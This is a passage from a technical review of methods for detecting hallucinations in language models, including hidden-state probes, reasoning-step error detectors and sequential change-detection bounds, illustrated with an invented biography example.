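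This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probes detect a switch from recall to invention. If Gemma writes Torvald's biography and runs out of facts after "University", Llama makes no such switch, because it is only reading the text. A Llama probe that flags "Viklund" must be responding to the content, or to how well the content fits what Llama has stored. The probe could work the same way on Llama's own answers. A model computes the same hidden states when it reads its own text as when it wrote it, so the probe could be checking a claim just after the model has produced it.

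The probes seem to depend on what the reading model knows. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, though larger models also have larger adapters. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that a probe on a small model flags true statements the model has no knowledge of. If so, a high score would mean that the reading model cannot confirm a claim. When a model reads its own text, this is nearly the same as not having stored the fact.

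None of this rules out a signal specific to the model that wrote the text. The most informative test would use facts that one model can state and another cannot. Suppose Gemma can state where Torvald died and Llama cannot. If the signal is specific to the writer, Gemma's probe should not flag "Gothenburg" in Gemma's text, though Llama's probe might. If Llama wrote the text instead, a correct answer would be a guess, and Llama's probe should be more likely than Gemma's to flag it.

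A detector can also work without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained separate models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score every token of solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions came from GPT-4o-mini, whose internals are not public. Four other models labelled the errors in the training data, and GPT-5 and o3 labelled those in the test data. These errors are more often faulty reasoning than failures to recall a fact.

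The detectors had to find the boundaries of errors themselves. Min and colleagues measured their success with a token-level F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On solutions that contained errors, the trained 8-billion-parameter model's F1 ranged from 60% to 69%, up from 46% to 49% before training. Even GPT-5's labels scored only 84% to 88% against the average of its labels and o3's, so the two labellers' labels often differed on which tokens were wrong.

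Token-level F1 is a stricter test than classifying entities whose boundaries are known, but neither measures how accurately a detector locates the start of an error. If a detector flags only the last seven tokens of every ten-token error, its precision is 100% and its recall is 70%. Its F1 is then 82%, higher than all of these results, even though it detects each error three tokens late.

These detectors also transferred less evenly than the probes. The 8-billion-parameter version worked well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B, but on one benchmark its F1 was 65% for GPT-4o-mini's solutions and only 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Adding Gemini's solutions and code examples to the training data greatly improved results on code but raised the F1 for Gemini's solutions on that benchmark by only one point.

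### From short answers to long ones

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, since a program can compare each answer with a known one. But linear probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA, which has short answers, had AUCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. On TriviaQA, the probes trained on long answers had AUCs within 0.05 of those trained on TriviaQA.

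In earlier work on short questions, Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using every position from the end of the question to the end of the response. The signal was strong immediately after the question, then weakened before peaking at the "exact answer tokens". Changing these tokens would change whether the answer is correct, as with "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe had an AUC of 0.85 at those tokens and 0.71 at the last token of the response.

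The early signal must reflect whether the model can answer the question at all. On short answers, a probe can get much of its accuracy from this signal. But a long biography has one prompt and dozens of details, some true and some false, so the difficulty of the prompt cannot distinguish the true details from the false ones. A probe trained on short answers may have learned to rely on a cue that barely changes within a long answer.

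Orgad and colleagues found that the last exact answer token was more informative than the first. This fits the span-max loss, which also lets evidence build up over a name, but it makes it harder to catch an error at its start. In the invented name "Viklund Medal", the best reading would come at "Medal", when the name is already complete.

Orgad and colleagues' probes also transferred poorly between tasks. When trained on one of ten datasets and tested on another, most did better than chance, but seldom much better than a method that used only the model's output scores. They beat that method mainly when the two tasks were similar, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness, each tied to a kind of skill. A probe trained on invented names may therefore miss a false step in an argument, or a summary that departs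 from its source.

### Finding the entity before judging it

Prasad and colleagues use two probes. The localisation probe reads Gemma's hidden states and predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the previous token. The classification probe then combines the hidden states across the whole entity and estimates the chance that the entity is unsupported, so it can run only after the entity ends.

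The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 when Gemini supplied the entity boundaries. With boundaries from the localisation probe and a fixed threshold of 0.7, the system caught 56% of the unsupported entities, and 85% of its alarms were correct. The threshold was strict, so the low detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that the probe separated the two classes much less well. By the paper's counts, the system raised about 0.9 false alarms per answer among roughly 50 other entities, a false positive rate of about 2%. Running the classification probe on the same answers with Gemini's boundaries and the same threshold would show how much the imperfect boundaries reduced performance.

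The matching rules are also lenient. A flagged span counts as a possible match if it covers more than half of a labelled error, or if more than half of it lies within one, and a language model decides the unclear cases. A matched span can therefore start several tokens before or after the error does. A span boundary alone doesn't indicate a transition, because the localisation probe marks where true entities start as well as false ones.

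The system is meant to repair errors. When the classification probe flags a claim, Gemma assesses it separately and keeps, corrects or withdraws it. A program then inserts any correction or withdrawal into the answer, and Gemma continues from there. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma to write better repairs through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score for each attempt. Two more probes on the original model supplied most of the score. At test time, Gemma wrote 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim, and the program chose one using the same probes.

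They report 58% fewer hallucinations than in the original model. The total has three parts, which their published counts make easier to follow:

| Condition | Unsupported entities per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no repairs inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Same answers, successfully repaired claims no longer counted | 7.4 | 13 points |

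Only the first 10 points come from a change in what the model writes unaided. The last 13 come from the repairs themselves, which withdrew claims more often than they corrected them. The largest part comes from how the inserted repairs affect the rest of the answer. Much of that effect occurs without the training. When the original model inserted its own repairs, its unsupported entities fell from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer.

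That result could mean that repairing one error prevents others, as the snowballing account would predict, or that a model becomes more careful after reading its own corrections, which is the explanation Prasad and colleagues favour. The trained model made 7% fewer claims when its repairs were in the text, but most of the improvement came from a lower error rate. Caution also fits better with Zhao and colleagues' test of altered biographies, where a planted error hardly affected what GPT-4o wrote next. Inserting needless corrections beside true claims would help separate the two explanations. If the later text improved just as much, stopping a chain of errors could not be the reason.

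Gemini produced the labels that trained the probes and also judged the final answers, so any type of error it misses would affect both. The 58% figure would be more convincing if people or an unrelated model also checked the repaired answers.

A false repair can make an answer worse. In one answer about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, Gemma first corrected a real mistake, an invented raid on a logging operation. Later it wrongly said it knew of no such case, and for the rest of the answer it kept describing the case and then retracting what it had said. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers.

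## Following internal scores through long reasoning

Later steps in a chain of reasoning usually depend on earlier ones, so one mistake can make every later step wrong. A score for a single token or entity cannot show whether an error still affects what the model writes later, so some researchers follow internal scores from step to step. They look for a score that stays high while the reasoning depends on an error, or for a sudden shift in the hidden states at the first error.

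### One error, two traces

Suppose a model works out how old Elna Torvald turned in 1950. She was born in 1921, so the answer is 29. The model writes:

1. I need her year of birth.
2. Torvald was born in 1912.
3. The question asks about 1950.
4. 1950 − 1912 = 38.
5. So she turned 38.

Only step 2 introduces an error, because the subtraction is correct. In another run, the model writes "No, she was born in 1921" at step 4 and ends with 29. Good detectors might give these scores:

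| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-level score, both runs | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prefix-level score, error kept | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prefix-level score, error corrected | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The step-level score covers only the current step, so it is the same in both runs. Only the prefix-level score, which covers all the reasoning so far, shows the correction.

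Unsupported words cluster, so neighbouring scores also help when each score is weak. Suppose some property is five times as common among unsupported words in RAGTruth as among supported ones. By Bayes' rule, finding it in a word raises the chance that the word is unsupported from 0.6% to 3% if the previous word was supported, and from 90% to 98% if the previous word was unsupported. Itkin attributes 44% of the recurrent network's advantage over a linear classifier to word order, and the rest to pooling evidence across words and to a more flexible classifier.

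### Training the two scores

Lu and colleagues trained both kinds of score on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The questions required combining facts or solving puzzles. Each sentence counted as a step, for a total of about 200,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled whether each step introduced an error and whether the reasoning up to and including that step was in a hallucinated state. In Llama's answers, it labeled 39% of steps as introducing an error and 59% as ending in a hallucinated state.

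The vector for each step is a weighted average of its tokens' hidden states, with the last token weighted about 2.7 times as heavily as the first. One probe computes the step-level score *sₜ* from this vector. Another computes the prefix-level score *cₜ* from the same vector and *sₜ*. Because *cₜ* is not computed from the previous step's prefix-level score, information about an old error can reach the probe only through the hidden states, which depend on all the earlier text.

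The prefix probe learns by minimising

*L* = (1/*T*) Σ *wₜ* BCE(*Aₜ*, *cₜ*) + λ Σ max(0, *sₜ* − *cₜ*)² *sₜ*²

Here *Aₜ* is the prefix label, *T* is the number of steps, and λ sets the strength of the second term. BCE is the same penalty for wrong scores that Obeso and colleagues use for their entity probes. The weight *wₜ* is 1 except at the last step, where it is larger. The second term penalises a prefix score *c* that is below the step score *s*. If *s* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.3, the term equals 0.6² × 0.9², or about 0.29, and if the two values are swapped, it is zero.

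| Model | Step-level AUC | Prefix-level AUC, all steps | Prefix-level AUC, last step | Accuracy, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek distillation | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 87.5% |

The score at the last step is used to judge the final answer. The 78% for Llama is much less impressive than it looks, because most of Llama's answers were wrong. If 77.3% of the test answers were wrong, a rule that flagged every answer would have an accuracy of 77.3% and an F1 of 87.2%. LLM-Check, a baseline with an AUC of only 0.57, has exactly those figures. The result for the DeepSeek model is stronger, since about half of its answers were wrong.

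At the standard threshold of 0.5, step-level probes found only about a third of the errors in the first third of Llama's reasoning, compared with over 80% in the last third. Yet the AUC was higher in the first third, at 0.89, than in the last, at 0.82. The probes were better at ranking errors above correct steps early in the reasoning, but they scored most early errors below the threshold.

### How soon the prefix score reacts

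Lu and colleagues define detection lag as the number of steps between the first hallucinated prefix and the first score above 0.5. They publish the results only on a normalised scale from 0 to 100, so the typical lag in steps is unknown, though two worked cases give some idea of it.

In one example, the model is asked when the person who wrote "I think, therefore I am" lived. It identifies René Descartes, then digresses to his birthplace and invents a town called Herveyn. The prefix score is 0.22 before the first error, 0.46 at the error and 0.77 one step later. The labels mark the reasoning as recovered at step 22, but the score is still 0.87 there and falls only to 0.71 by the last step, step 29. The detector would still flag the final answer, 1596 to 1650, even though it is correct.

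The other case is a puzzle about five golfers, in which the model falsely claims at step 12 that two compatible clues contradict each other. The score jumps from 0.24 to 0.52, although the labels show no error until step 24. Lu and colleagues call this an early warning, but their commentary describes step 12 as a false claim, so the labels probably marked the error too late.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) separates the step where an error originates from the step where it first becomes visible. On elementary mathematics problems, its method found the first wrong step in 68–81% of faulty solutions, depending on the test setting, which was up to six percentage points better than GoV, a competing method.

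### Is the persistence observed or built in?

Lu and colleagues conclude that a hallucinated state builds up quickly and clears slowly. Much of that pattern is already in the training data. Claude had access to whether the final answer was correct when it assigned the labels, and the researchers discarded any example whose last prefix label did not match the answer's correctness, so every wrong answer ends in a hallucinated state. The loss gives extra weight to that last label, and its second term pushes the prefix score up when the step score rises but never pushes it down when the step score falls.

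The golfer puzzle shows how badly this rule can mislead. According to the question, Mya finished second to last, and the model chose that option. The answer key contradicts the question by putting Dan in that position. The reasoning contains many real errors, but the last label is "hallucinated" because the key is wrong.

The Descartes case is better evidence of real persistence, because the score stayed high for eight steps after the labels had recovered. But a probe trained mostly on errors that last until the end may learn that recovery is rare. To tell these explanations apart, an annotator could label each prefix without seeing the later steps or the answer, and the researchers could retrain the probe without the one-way term. If the score still fell slowly after corrections, the training would be a much less likely cause of the persistence.

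Hidden states can also persist for reasons unrelated to error. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, fitted a model that assigns each sentence of a chain of reasoning to one of a few internal states, without using error labels. Across eight language models, the average chance of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next was between 0.70 and 0.82. At 0.8, a state lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 sentences on average. The states matched stages of reasoning. Ordinary and reasoning models still differed when the researchers kept only problems both had solved.

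A slowly changing score could therefore reflect the stage of the reasoning rather than its truth. But the states seem to carry some information about failure. Harrasse and colleagues used them to drop unpromising lines of reasoning, which beat majority voting over sampled answers in 11 of 12 tests.

### The first error as an unusual movement

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) look for a jump instead of a lasting state. They average the last layer's hidden states over each reasoning step to get one point per step, then follow the path of these points. They hypothesize that correct reasoning produces ordinary movements along this path and that the first error produces an unusual one.

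Most movement in hidden states reflects topic and wording, so they first look for directions that matter for errors. For a single direction, their contrastive projection computes

(difference in means)² + variance of first-error steps − α × variance of correct steps

Suppose α is 1 and the means differ by 2 along each of two directions. If the variances along the first direction are 1.5 for first errors and 1 for correct steps, its value is 4.5. If the corresponding variances along the second direction are 5 and 6, its value is 3. The first direction is more useful because correct steps vary less along it. The method keeps the 16 best directions and measures each step's position, speed, acceleration and change of direction within them.

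Along one direction, a path's values might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3, with the first error at step 4. The movements between steps are then 0.1, −0.1, 2.0, −1.5 and −0.3. The path returns towards normal even if the reasoning never recovers. In the reported data, 83.9% of first-error steps were more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, compared with 41.1% of later steps. If correct steps followed a bell curve, 32% of them would also be that far out, so the later steps look almost normal.

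This seems to contradict the lasting state that Lu and colleagues describe, but each result partly reflects a design choice. Alvarez and Baheri gave steps after the first error only a quarter of the weight when they chose the directions, because they wanted to single out the first error. A projection that separated all later steps from correct ones might show more persistence.

### A teacher with labels and a student without

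They built two detectors. The "teacher" uses the correctness labels of the solution it is scoring, so it cannot be used on unlabelled solutions. The "student" learns to imitate the teacher from hidden states alone, but it reads the whole solution in both directions, so it cannot raise an alarm during generation. They tested both on ProcessBench and PRM800K, two sets of mathematical solutions with labelled steps.

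| Method | ProcessBench, step AUC | ProcessBench, first error found | PRM800K, step AUC | PRM800K, first error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 68.7% | 0.985 | 88.4% |
| Student | 0.75 | 34.4% | 0.998 | 92.9% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 46.3% | 0.545 | 43.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.68 | 24.4% | 0.91 | 68.8% |

On ProcessBench, the student ranked steps much better than entropy but was worse at finding the first error. This is possible because every step after the first error counts as wrong, so a detector can get a good AUC by giving high scores to later steps. Entropy's 46.3% may also overstate its ability to find errors, because a detector that never flags a step is right about every solution without an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains that the usual ProcessBench score avoids this problem by taking the harmonic mean of accuracy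 on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. Such a detector would score zero.

Alvarez and Baheri treat the teacher as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states. But the teacher measures each step's distance from the average of that solution's correct steps, which can separate correct steps from wrong ones even when the hidden states carry no signal. Suppose the hidden states are random and *n* correct steps define the average. The mean squared distance from the average is then proportional to 1 − 1/*n* for those steps and 1 + 1/*n* for any other step. With three correct steps, the mean squared distance is twice as large for the wrong steps as for the correct ones.

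This artefact would also carry over to any model, which may help explain why the teacher's AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 when the training and test models differed. The artefact is probably not the whole explanation, because the teacher's AUC on ProcessBench dropped to 0.59 when its training data came only from other datasets.

The student transferred badly to other models and datasets. Its AUC was about 0.94 on the model that supplied its training data and 0.33–0.59 on the others. At 0.33, it usually ranked correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Some failure across models is expected, since the same coordinate in two models' hidden states need not represent the same thing. The failure across datasets is more serious. When PRM800K was left out of training, the student found the first error in only 9.7% of PRM800K solutions, down from 92.9%.

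They also prove that the first error can be located if it causes a large enough jump. This guarantee weakens as more correct steps come before the error, because each one could cause a false alarm. The experiments have to test whether real errors cause jumps that large.

### Reasoning errors and failed recall

In the Torvald example, "born in 1912" is a recall error, while "1950 − 1921 = 39" would be a reasoning error. ProcessBench and PRM800K mostly test reasoning errors, because mathematics problems usually supply the facts needed to solve them. Lu and colleagues include both kinds of error (Herveyn is invented, and the golfer puzzle requires only logic) but do not report accuracy separately for each.

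Alvarez and Baheri also used two datasets of factual statements, HaluEval and TruthfulQA. The student found the first error in 78.6% of cases on HaluEval and 96.8% on TruthfulQA. When they left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the student on it, the step-level AUC was 0.58 for HaluEval and 0.51 for TruthfulQA. Training on the other datasets, including the mathematics, therefore barely helped the student detect false statements of fact.

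*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) studies a task closer to factual recall. Its method detects factual errors in individual steps of medical reasoning from how the hidden state changes from layer to layer within each step. Correct and wrong steps differ in the sequence across layers, not in any single layer. The method might also work on a biography, because it does not depend on a chain of earlier conclusions.

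The idea of a lasting prefix state is less likely to apply to biographies, because most details in a biography do not depend on one another. Zhao and colleagues found that a planted false birth date had almost no effect on later accuracy. A report that builds an argument on an invented figure would be more like the reasoning in these studies. Treating everything after the first error as wrong would also mislabel most biographies, because supported details often follow unsupported ones.

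The units are also too coarse. Torvald's education, medal, field of work and place of death are all in one sentence, so a step-level score could show that the sentence contains an error but not whether the error is "Viklund" or "Lund".

### Shifts at recall phrases

A change in the hidden states may also accompany recall itself. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions without the images and asked it to imagine each scene. At each generated token, they compared the similarities between the model's hidden states for different captions with a vision model's similarities between the corresponding images. Alignment is high when captions of similar images have similar hidden states.

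Alignment changed in stages as the model wrote a generic opening, repeated the prompt, recalled information and described the scene. The researchers then turned off the model's thinking mode and started its answer with "Let me recall what I know". Alignment rose sharply at this phrase, before the text contained anything about the scene. Testing a phrase of the same length that is unrelated to recall would show whether the rise depended on the original phrase's meaning.

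The stages disappeared when a different model read the same text, whereas the entity probes work nearly as well on other models' answers. This difference suggests that part of what happens during recall is specific to the model that is writing. When Qwen read answers from a weaker model, OLMo3-7B-Think, alignment first improved as more tokens entered the average and then declined. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later text conflicted with what Qwen had stored. In one example, OLMo placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario.

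Alignment is a property of the whole set of captions, so it cannot show whether the model recalled the right facts for any particular caption. To test whether the shift is related to confabulation, an experimenter could compare captions about places the model has and has not learned about. If the phrase raised alignment equally for both, the shift would not indicate successful recall.

### Signals before an invented object

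Some of the most direct claims that warning signs precede confabulation come from research on image description. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, recorded how two vision-language models distributed their attention over the tokens before each object they named. Attention became more diffuse before invented objects than before real ones, and the difference grew closer to the object's name. A small classifier that used only these earlier tokens had an AUC of 0.91 for both models.

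The choice of examples could explain much of this, because Hu and colleagues discarded every real object that came after the first invented one. Suppose a caption names eight objects, and the fifth and seventh are invented. Ranking all eight by position alone gives an AUC of 0.75. Discarding the sixth and eighth, which are real, raises the AUC to 1.0. Even without this selection, *IKOD* (2025) found that invented objects appeared 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points further into the caption than real ones, depending on the model.

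Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested position directly in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. Across six models, an object's position in the caption had an average AUC of 0.80 for detecting hallucinations, compared with 0.81 for the best internal signal, the share of attention on the image. They then removed the sentences before an object, and in a separate test replaced them with neutral text. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the resulting drop in the image-attention score. The *HALMES* classifier also uses attention to the image, so it needs the same test.

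Hu and colleagues have some evidence that their signal is useful. They used it to decide when to apply corrections that suppress invented objects, and it triggered the corrections at about 70% of tokens. With this method, 12.3% of the objects mentioned were invented, compared with 14.6% when the corrections were applied at random to the same share of tokens. A fairer comparison would apply the corrections to the last 70% of every caption.

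Early errors in captions may also lead to later ones. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that removing invented objects from the second sentence reduced the number of invented objects in later sentences. This effect is closer to a lasting false state than anything Zhao and colleagues saw in biographies, perhaps because an invented object changes the scene that the rest of the caption has to describe.

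A biography written from memory has no image to attend to, so at most the spread of attention could serve as a warning there.

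## How quickly an onset can be detected

An AUC does not measure how many tokens pass between the start of an error and the alarm. Itkin measured that delay for answers in RAGTruth and used statistical theory to estimate how short it could be. At the main setting, the fastest detector took 11.5 tokens on average, and most unsupported spans have ended by then. The detector also missed about three-quarters of the onsets.

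### False alarms and the CUSUM rule

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to detect a change in a stream of data as the data arrive. It assumes the measurements follow one probability distribution before the change and another after it. Here the change is the onset of an unsupported span, and the measurements are features of each token.

The detection delay is the number of tokens from the onset to the alarm. Any detector can shorten this delay by raising more alarms, so delays are comparable only at the same rate of false alarms. Itkin therefore fixes a false-alarm budget, the average number of supported tokens between false alarms.

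The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single token's score passes a threshold. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence from successive tokens instead:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *ℓₜ*), where *ℓₜ* = ln [*p₁*(*xₜ*) / *p₀*(*xₜ*)]

Here *xₜ* stands for the features of token *t*, *p₁* is how common those features are among unsupported tokens, and *p₀* is how common they are among supported ones. The score *ℓₜ* is positive when the features are more typical of unsupported text. The sum never drops below zero, so a long supported passage cannot build up a negative total that hides a later error.

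Suppose eight tokens from Torvald's biography have the scores below and the threshold is 2.5.

| Token | Uppsala | University | won | the | Viklund | Medal | for | her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score *ℓₜ* | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Sum *Sₜ* | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The alarm sounds at "Medal", one token late, although neither word of the name reaches the threshold of 2.5 alone. A threshold of 1.5 would catch the onset at "Viklund", but a threshold of 0.3 would raise a false alarm at "won". The sum is still 1.3 two tokens after the name ends, so CUSUM is poor at locating the end of a span.

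*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same trade-off with a simulated stream whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 measurements. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 measurements later. With a threshold of 1, it would detect the shift much sooner but would already have raised a false alarm at measurement 112.

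### A model of short, repeated spans

Itkin models the labels with the two-state chain described earlier. In RAGTruth, an unsupported token is followed by another with probability 0.907, so unsupported spans average about 11 tokens. A supported token is followed by an unsupported one with probability 0.0044, so supported spans average about 227 tokens.

These tokens appear to be whole words, because the features come from the detector in Itkin's companion paper, which labels words, and the test answers average 126 tokens, close to the 131 words that Niu and colleagues report for the corpus. The delays would be somewhat longer if measured in the model's own tokens.

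The chain moves in and out of unsupported text repeatedly, but Itkin judges the detectors only on the first onset in each answer. This simplification is reasonable for short answers, but not exact. Niu and colleagues found an average of 1.9 unsupported spans in answers that had at least one.

Itkin also tested whether the chain needs a longer memory. Letting the next label depend on two, three or four previous labels improved the fit by less than 0.35% for each additional label. This supports the chain as a description of neighbouring words, but it doesn't test whether the risk of an onset rises over an answer (the third picture) or whether it is the same in every answer. The risk clearly differs between answers. GPT-4 produced 0.06 unsupported spans per hundred words when it answered questions, while Llama 2 13B produced 1.53 when it described businesses. The chain's single value, 0.44 per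 hundred supported words, averages over these differences.

A late alarm is less useful because the span may already have ended. In this model, the chance that a span is still running *n* tokens after its onset is 0.907*ⁿ*, or 61% after five tokens and 38% after ten.

### The theoretical minimum

A result by the statistician Gary Lorden gives a lower bound on the average delay:

delay ≥ ln γ / *D*

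Here γ is the false-alarm budget and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the unsupported distribution from the supported one, which equals the average score *ℓₜ* on an unsupported token. Each unsupported token supplies *D* nats of evidence on average, and a detector with budget γ has to collect about ln γ nats before it can afford an alarm. Itkin estimates *D* at 3.5 nats, so for a budget of 100 the bound is

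ln(100) / 3.5 = 4.6 / 3.5 = 1.3 tokens

According to Xie and colleagues, this bound requires that the measurements be independent of one another and that the change be lasting, and it is exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. Under these conditions, CUSUM reaches the bound if it is computed with the true distributions from before and after the change.

Most of these conditions don't hold for text. Several of Itkin's features are running averages, so neighbouring tokens share much of their evidence, which makes the bound too optimistic. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests defining the change relative to what came before, because a model's successive outputs depend on each other. Unsupported spans also end, and *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) covers changes whose length is random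 and geometrically distributed, as span lengths are in Itkin's chain. It maximises the chance of detection instead of minimising the average delay, which is closer to what a reader needs when a false name is only two words long.

The estimate of *D* is also weak. Itkin obtains 3.5 nats by assuming that 33 features are independent and normally distributed. A nearest-neighbour method gives 2.8 nats and a bound of 1.6 tokens, but it is imprecise. In a later test, adding uninformative random features lowered that kind of estimate by 0.59 nats.

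A rough check suggests the usable evidence per token is much lower. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a divergence of 3.5 nats would give a detector an AUC of about 0.97 on single tokens. In Itkin's companion paper, a neural network that scored each word separately from the same features had an AUC of 0.765. Under the same assumption, this implies about 0.5 nats per token and a minimum delay of about nine tokens. The two figures could both be right if a few unsupported words have very distinctive features and the rest look ordinary. The average evidence would then be high, but many onsets would still provide very little.

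### Measured delays

Itkin tested the detectors on 2,700 answers, of which 943 contained an unsupported span. Two detectors score each token separately, one with a linear formula and one with boosted decision trees, which can combine features in more complicated ways. The others use a recurrent network, which reads from left to right and carries forward a summary of earlier tokens. Itkin either applied a threshold directly to the network's score or added up the scores with CUSUM.

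Each cell gives the average delay in tokens for the onsets a detector caught, with the share caught in brackets. The last row is a rough estimate for alarms raised at random moments, not one of Itkin's results.

| Detector | Budget of 50 | Budget of 100 | Budget of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token separately | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Boosted trees, each token separately | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
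| Recurrent network, threshold | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Theoretical minimum | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Random alarms (estimate) | 33 (28%) | 38 (29%) | 41 (21%) |

At a budget of 100, the recurrent CUSUM detects an onset nearly 20 tokens sooner than the linear detector. Most of the gain comes from scoring each token better. Replacing the linear formula with boosted trees cuts the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the trees' scores with CUSUM cuts it by another 4.5. Switching to the recurrent network cuts it by a further 1.9, which is within the margin of error. This fits Snel and Oh's finding that the first token of a span carries most of the signal, since a detector gains little by waiting for later tokens that add almost no evidence.

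Even 11.5 tokens is a long delay, since only about a third of spans in the two-state model last that long. In Torvald's biography, an alarm 11.5 tokens after "Viklund" would come after the text had ended.

The averages also leave out onsets that a detector missed. When Itkin counts each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens.

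### Early alarms and lucky ones

Itkin counts an onset as caught if the first alarm comes at or after it, however late, and as missed if the first alarm comes before it. A detector can therefore catch an onset by luck or miss it because of an earlier false alarm. A comparison with random alarms shows how large these effects are.

Suppose alarms occur at random, once per 100 tokens on average, in a 130-token answer whose first onset is equally likely to be anywhere. There is a 56% chance that no alarm comes before the onset and a 27% chance that none comes in the whole answer. The difference, 29%, is the chance that the first alarm comes after the onset and counts as a catch. These catches come an average of 38 tokens after the onset.

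The linear detector catches 31% of onsets after 30.8 tokens, which is barely better than random alarms. The recurrent CUSUM catches slightly fewer onsets than random alarms would, but it catches them more than three times as quickly, so it does respond to something near the onset. With misses included, random alarms would have an average delay of about 50 tokens, similar to the detectors' 56 to 66, though the 50-token figure depends heavily on where onsets fall.

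Early alarms probably also explain why the recurrent CUSUM catches more onsets at a budget of 200 (32%) than at a budget of 50 (19%), even though a stricter budget should make a detector miss more. With fewer false alarms, more answers reach their first onset before any alarm has sounded. At a budget of 200, the detector also catches clearly more onsets than random alarms would. It might therefore have caught some of the onsets it missed at looser budgets if it had kept running after a false alarm.

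An early alarm can be useful. In Chakrabarti's experiments, a model's disagreement with a stronger model typically peaked several tokens before the labelled onset. If a detector picked up this signal and raised an alarm before the onset, the alarm would count as a failure under Itkin's scoring.

### Why the detectors are slower than the bound

The bound assumes that a detector uses all the evidence in the features. For a detector that adds up an imperfect score, Itkin replaces *D* with the score's information rate, *I*, which can equal *D* only if the score is a rescaled or shifted version of the true log-likelihood ratio. If the scores on supported tokens roughly follow a bell curve,

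*I* ≈ 2*m*² / σ²

where *m* is half the gap between the average scores of unsupported and supported tokens, and σ is the spread of scores on supported tokens. For the recurrent network, *m* is 0.82 and σ is 1.25, which gives 0.86 nats per token. Itkin's direct measurement is 0.78 nats, less than a quarter of the 3.5 in the features. The predicted delay is then

ln(100) / 0.78 = 5.9 tokens

The observed delay of 11.5 tokens is about twice the predicted delay. The prediction treats successive scores as independent, but the network's scores stay correlated for about 22 tokens. The standard correction for correlated data predicts 126 tokens, which is far too long, because it applies to detectors that wait much longer than the correlation lasts.

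Itkin tried several ways to raise the information rate. Rescaling the scores cannot help, because doubling every score also doubles *m*, σ and the alarm threshold. Reshaping the scores to match the observed error rates raised *I* only from 0.78 to 0.87. Training the network to keep its scores steadier on supported tokens reduced σ and *m* in proportion, and the delay with misses included fell from 55.4 to 54.9 tokens.

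Itkin sampled each Llama 2 7B answer five more times and measured how strongly the new versions contradicted each sentence. This added 0.83 nats to the features, by the nearest-neighbour estimate, but did not make the detector faster either. Combining 64 values from inside the recurrent network, instead of using its single output score, gave delays of 12.7 and 18.1 tokens with two different methods.

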